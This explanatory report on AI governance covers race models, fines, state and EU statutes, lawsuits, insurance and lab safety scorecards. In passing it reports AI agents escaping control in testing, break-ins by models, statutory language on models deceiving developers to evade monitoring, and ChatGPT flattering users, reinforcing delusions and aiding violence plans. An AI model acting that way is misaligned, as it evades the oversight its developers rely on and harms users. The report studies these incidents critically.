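Labs probably run less legal risk if they agree on minimum safety tests than if they agree on launch dates. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on research. A law that set the pace would largely remove that risk, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also need no formal agreement to pace themselves, because each watches its rival and responds. American law generally allows companies to copy each other independently, but officials could become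 suspicious if rivals exchanged secret figures to do so.

Altman said in July on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that did not look like collusion or let the largest developers shut out competitors through regulation. He also accepted that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies.

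Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this charge against Amodei's plan. He wrote that the leading labs could afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but didn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses the first complaint, but a newcomer would still face the full cost once it reached the frontier. Regulators could lower this barrier by paying for the tests and keeping the labs' employees off the body that sets the thresholds. The labs also have a financial reason to want fewer competitors. After the release of the Chinese open model Kimi K3, Dean Ball, who leads strategic foresight at OpenAI, said that such models could undermine the leading labs' business. The labs' safety warnings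 could still be true, but their financial interest is a reason to let someone else judge which models are too dangerous.

Gan's model gives a reason to prefer openness to a closed club. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings secret. Immediate publication would also help developers in other countries that had not joined any agreement.

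### Who should set the pace

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much governments should do. In July OpenAI opposed direct government regulation of models and proposed that independent industry organisations check them. Its November plan also relies on the labs, although Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Anthropic's Amodei says that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also wants companies to agree on voluntary standards because laws take time, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

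Some members of Congress think pacing is too weak, whoever sets it. Ro Khanna told Amodei in September that his first plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Ted Lieu welcomed outside evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would avoid the question of how fast to go, but officials would still have to define what it covered and check whether anyone was breaking it.

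The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments such as the Accord. It has also taken steps with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. In 2025, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, mainly to coordinate AI development and rules rather than to slow development down.

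Amodei believes American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants to protect this lead with controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote use of data centres and better defences against theft, so that American labs can slow down without falling behind. The common rule in Gan's scenario would add 51 months, more than four times the largest lead Amodei describes. American labs could not slow down that much and stay ahead unless Chinese developers also slowed, either by agreement or because they lacked chips.

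Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. The delay in discovering cheating would then be especially important. Neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading labs, so an agreement would need some other way to detect a hidden training run before it produced a decisive lead.

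## Using law, liability and public pressure to change the incentives

Labs that agree to slow down can still gain by breaking the agreement, and they have little power to punish each other. Legislators, courts, insurers, customers and voters can make carelessness more expensive, or take away the advantage it gives a lab over careful rivals, for example by keeping an untested model off the market.

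### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose two labs are about to launch similar models, and each can finish or skip the last month of safety tests. The table gives one lab's average profit in billions of dollars, first with no penalty and then with a $24 billion fine that a lab has a 50% chance of paying if it skips the tests.

| Own choice | No fine, rival tests | No fine, rival skips | Fine, rival tests | Fine, rival skips |
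|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Skip | 60 | 40 | 48 | 28 |

Without a fine, a lab earns $10 billion more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does, so both labs skip it and each makes $40 billion. The fine costs a lab that skips testing $12 billion on average, so testing becomes more profitable. Both labs then test, and each makes $50 billion and pays no fine. A company that cares only about profit could therefore want a law that would fine it for skipping testing, provided the law also applies to its rival.

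To deter a lab from skipping safety tests, a fine must exceed the gain from skipping them divided by the chance of having to pay. If the gain is $10 billion, the fine must exceed $20 billion if the authorities catch half of all breaches, and $100 billion if they catch a tenth. Managers may respond less than this arithmetic suggests, just as volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race responded less than expected when the risk of a setback rose. A regulator who can block the launch doesn't need such large fines, because an untested model earns nothing while it is off the market.

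### What the statutes require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both impose their most extensive duties on companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

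The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a lab's framework to describe how the lab reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in its own work, how it uses outside assessors, and which governance practices ensure that staff follow the procedures. A lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither state sets a limit on acceptable risk or requires official approval of a model before launch.

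The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Labs can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which covers company organisation in more detail than the Act. Signatories must say who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them and who independently checks the work, much like the "three lines" model used in banks. They must also give these people enough staff, money and computing power.

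METR noted in its comparison of policies that the code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is close to a pause commitment, although the lab makes the judgement itself.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
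| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties. A stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million. Legislators also narrowed SB 53 by dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They did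 so to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The EU's fines are much larger but could still be too small to deter labs. A lab with a turnover of €50 billion would pay at most €1.5 billion. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, that fine would deter only breaches worth less than €750 million. But the European Commission can also demand access to a model and order a lab to reduce its risks, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also restrict or recall a model, which would take away the gain from launching early. According to the Commission, labs must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it can start asking questions before a release.

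The American laws leave a gap in what labs must report. Under New York's definition, which closely follows California's, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a lab could argue that it did not have to report a similar attack.

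New York is adding staff to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter. Illinois will go further in January 2027 by requiring independent compliance audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports.

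It is too early to know how firmly the states will enforce these duties. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

### Suing a lab after something goes wrong

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied mainly on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (a condition that endangers the community at large). Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while breaking its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during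 testing but refused to give details of every incident.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The order could matter more than the penalties because it would apply before the next accident. The penalties are hard to predict. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted ten million misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $25 billion, but the court could set a far lower sum.

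OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has found. Even if true, this is not a complete defence. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the judge reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

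Bonta is suing over misleading statements to try to make OpenAI answer in court for promises it made voluntarily. If he wins, labs will have more reason to keep their safety promises, but also to make fewer of them.

Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This restriction would go further than any of the statutes, but it would bind only OpenAI, so rival labs could continue developing such models.

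*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the states are following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta. That sum is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation.

Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change what labs do. In September 2025, after a family alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, California Attorney General Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the steps OpenAI had taken, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Florida sued in June 2026, and OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that August. OpenAI may have planned these changes anyway. The changes also concern harms with identifiable victims, who can sue while the company can still pay.

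Damages deter much less when the harm could exceed the company's value. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can save $15 billion by skipping a month of tests, and that skipping them raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The expected harm to the public is $100 billion, but the lab can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It saves money by skipping the tests even if it is certain a court would hold it responsible. In practice, victims would also have to prove which lab's model caused the harm, and after the worst disasters there might be no working courts.

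The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If one accident in 1,000 of a certain kind would cause a $10 trillion disaster, a lab would pay about $10 billion extra for each of the others. The lab would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money. However, a court would struggle to estimate the probability of the disaster.

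Amodei wants labs to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law, but he thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### What insurers will cover

An insurer that must pay for a lab's accidents has a reason to inspect the lab and charge it less if it is careful. But most AI insurance on sale covers more ordinary problems. Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses from chatbots' mistakes.

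Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI claims. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude such claims from some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Liability policies also have a maximum payout and usually exclude war and deliberate wrongdoing.

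Insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks partly because they have no record of past catastrophes to base prices on. One popular model could also cause thousands of claims at once, so an insurer couldn't rely on most of its customers going without a claim in any given year.

In the American nuclear industry, each operator buys its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. This gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. AI labs could form a similar pool, but careless labs would have little reason to join unless the law required it. US nuclear law also limits operators' total liability, which weakens the deterrent against the worst accidents.

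### Customers, investors, protesters and voters

Customers can change a lab's behaviour within days, though not always towards safety. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered them. That August, it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers because many of them missed it. Florida's lawyers now argue that the flattery was a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Few customers will ever see how a lab tests an unreleased model, so they are unlikely to complain about that testing.

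Investors mostly push labs to go faster. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. To earn that money back, labs have to outpace competitors and stop customers from switching to cheaper open models. Shareholders would also lose from a disaster, but there is no well-documented case of investors making a frontier lab delay a model for safety.

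Protests have achieved little so far. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop, and others fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company stopped. Warnings from the labs' own staff have had a more visible effect, such as the chief executives' statements after Coxon's resignation.

Most states elect their attorney general, so voters can act through that office. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat, so labs can't expect relief just because one party loses an election.

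In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, although AI seemed to decide few races. A new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Trump has said he will not slow AI down. The new Congress can more easily hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which do not need his consent.

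Congress could also weaken the existing rules by replacing state laws with a milder national one (preemption). Amodei opposes this and wants any federal safety law to let states be stricter in most areas.

### How rules can miss their target

Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that smaller ones can't. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 0.01% for one with sales of $50 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accuses Amodei of supporting only regulation that favours Anthropic, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs.

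California and New York reduce this problem by exempting companies below the revenue threshold from most of the duties, but this means a small company with a dangerous model does not have to write a safety framework. Karpf proposes stronger government enforcement, including of existing consumer law. He argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

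Labs may also comply only on paper. Both states can fine a lab for breaking its own framework, so the legally safest framework promises very little. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as proof that a lab will write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary.

An Illinois-style audit would show whether a lab had kept its promises, but not whether they were strict enough. New York's new AI office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It might ask for more specific commitments.

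A lab could also try to avoid the rules by moving. Changing its headquarters would not free it from the RAISE Act, which covers any model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. The EU's rules likewise apply to models that a company offers in Europe. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta refused to sign the EU code, citing legal uncertainties. Meta must still obey the Act. A lab could escape the rules more completely by building a model elsewhere and using it only for its own research.

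Even a lab's threat to move could make a government more lenient. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, which suggests that such threats have limited influence.

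Foreign labs are harder to reach. A state can fine a Chinese company that sells a service to its residents, if the company has assets there to seize. But it can do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

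## Judging a lab's organisation from outside

Most people who want to know how a lab is run have to rely on its published policies, grades from outside groups, and news of what it has done, because they will never read its logs or interview its staff. The grades are the easiest to use, but they are based largely on documents the labs write about themselves.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The institute released the Summer 2026 edition in July and still listed it as current in early December.

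The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed people. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure.

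The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, then gave letter grades. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six areas.

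| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C since the winter edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. One grade step higher in a single area would have added 0.05 to its overall score and restored the C+, and the same change would have given Anthropic a B-. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too wide for such a change to close.

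The written comments are often more useful than the grades. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said this suggested that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

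The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't check whether one harsh or lenient expert moved an average. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 to call for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify. It came last, and objected that the method does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

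The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are true and that its method may undervalue safety culture. Its evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in in July. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model works, which matters to anyone choosing a supplier.

### SaferAI's ratings and other trackers

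SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, rates companies' frontier safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It shared its indicators and evidence with the Future of Life Institute for the safety frameworks area of the institute's own ratings. If both organisations rate a framework poorly, they may be relying on the same evidence.

Few people keep track of whether labs do what they promised. In 2025 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, began tracking whether companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scores companies' safety practices more broadly, and his other site, AI Safety Claims, examines the arguments they make for their models' safety. He last updated both sites in September 2025.

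Outsiders can partly judge a lab's organisation by comparing old and new versions of its policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, December 2025, revised 2026) does this for two companies, neither of which gave a clear reason for its changes. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils that reviewed its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards in February 2025, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

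### How SaferAI scored 12 frameworks

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well, and 100% on one where nobody could reasonably ask for more. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

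| Company | Total | Governance | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 75% | 10% |
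| Magic | 11% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 0% |

The median total score was 18%, while a company that copied its peers' best answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. The difference was largest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best combination would have scored 75%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by borrowing from each other, without waiting for new research.

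Some of the best answers may be promises that are easy to make, though. G42, an Emirati technology company, scored 90% for its commitment to yearly outside audits. It is not at the frontier, so it has less to lose from a strict rule. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose.

Governance makes up a quarter of a company's final score. Within governance, decision-making counts for 25%, advice and challenge, audit, and board oversight for 20% each, culture for 10%, and transparency for 5%. Culture therefore makes up only 2.5% of the final score.

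A policy of halting work when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25% of the total score. The researchers gave Anthropic half marks for the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. If the new version had received nothing, Anthropic's total would have fallen by only 1.6 points. A reader who looked only at the totals could easily miss that Anthropic had dropped the promise critics cared about most.

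Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The researchers looked for a commitment to build such a culture, or for parts of one, such as risk training and safety drills. Nvidia scored highest because it promises in its framework to run drills and to make risk awareness part of engineers' daily work. A company that trains its staff every month but leaves this out of its framework would get no credit for it, so the scores are weak evidence of how staff behave. They do strongly suggest that most companies have promised little.

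### Two sentences from xAI

xAI, now SpaceXAI, got 75% for its speak-up culture because of two sentences in its framework. One allows employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. The other says they have whistleblower protections if they warn government agencies about an imminent threat to the public. The researchers called this "fairly light on details". Without the two sentences, xAI's mark for culture as a whole would have been 33%. With them it was 58%, second only to Anthropic's.

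xAI's public record is much less reassuring. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its test results. Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded limits in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published the next month, left those limits out.

In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer, wrote on X that he had resigned because xAI told him to delete a post or be fired. The post had ranked the company's forthcoming model below some of OpenAI's. This is some evidence of how xAI treats employees who speak up, though it is one man's account, it predates the final framework, and the dispute was not about safety. An employee who remembered it might still hesitate to rely on the promise. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for governance and found no evidence of a meaningful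 safety team.

None of this proves that xAI has punished anyone for reporting a danger, so the promise may be sincere. A score based on the policy can't show whether it is.

Meta scored 0% for speak-up culture because its framework does not mention the subject. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's separate whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but objected that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

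A precise rule can still be weak. For example, xAI's framework lets it deploy a model that is dishonest in just under half of the cases on the MASK test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives credit mainly for having a rule, and acknowledges that it could not assess whether the rules were any good.

### Signs that are costly to fake

A lab's conduct is better evidence of care than its policies when a careless lab would be unlikely to act the same way. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is careful. If 90% of careful labs and 70% of careless ones publish a good whistleblowing policy, finding one should raise the outsider's estimate to only 56%. If 60% of careful labs but 15% of careless ones would delay an important release after a bad test, seeing such a delay should raise it to 80%. These percentages are invented, but anyone judging a lab has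 to guess roughly at the real ones.

| Sign | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab delays a release at a known cost | Managers put a test result ahead of sales | The product was not ready, or the lab was short of chips | The date of the test, and what the lab did with its computers |
| It publishes a bad finding | It looks for its own faults and admits them | The law required it, or somebody else was about to reveal it | Who knew first, and whether the account later changed |
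| It upholds a safety objection | Staff can stop something managers want | Objectors win only when little is at stake | What the decision cost, and where the objector works a year later |
| It gives a critic access | It is willing to be proved wrong | It chose a mild critic, or controls what the critic publishes | The critic's earlier work and the contract |
| It keeps a promise that has become expensive | The rule binds the people who wrote it | The lab had already narrowed the rule | Earlier versions of the policy |

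A missing sign is harder to interpret. A lab that has never delayed a release may be reckless, or it may never have had a test result that justified a delay. Observers can also easily count one event twice, for example when a lab delays a release and then publishes the test that caused the delay.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic came first on both scorecards, so its conduct is a good check on them.

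Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February, just as keeping it might have become expensive. That timing makes the change the clearest sign against the company. In Anthropic's favour, SaferAI's researchers noted that it explained the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own changes.

In the first half of the year Anthropic also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A careless company would probably have kept the money, although a public refusal can help with recruitment. The Future of Life Institute reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did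 not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. But a company that doesn't know how a customer used its model will struggle to enforce its limits.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos from April to June, giving up some of its lead, either out of caution or because it was short of computing power. An outsider judging Anthropic should not count the time in June when the US government blocked foreigners' access on national security grounds, since Anthropic did not choose that delay. NDTV reported that the government lifted the ban on 30 June.

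On 30 July the company reported three break-ins by its own models. This is a good sign because it could probably have kept them secret for longer, but it had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Its later admission that the models were partly to blame mostly corrected the first account, so it doesn't count as a second good sign.

Anthropic does better on access than on any other sign. By the end of the autumn it had let METR's embedded team in, even though METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May. The worrying interpretation is based on how much evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's separate study of 5 November.

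There is no well-documented case of an Anthropic employee objecting to a launch and winning. One may have happened privately, since companies rarely publicise their internal arguments. Without a documented case, outsiders can see that Anthropic's leaders sometimes choose caution, but not whether anyone could force them to be cautious. The B for governance and the 90% for speak-up culture don't show this either.

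The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November offers a chance to test it again. If neither METR nor Anthropic has published evidence by spring that the delay was voluntary and slowed the company's research, outsiders should give the delay little weight.
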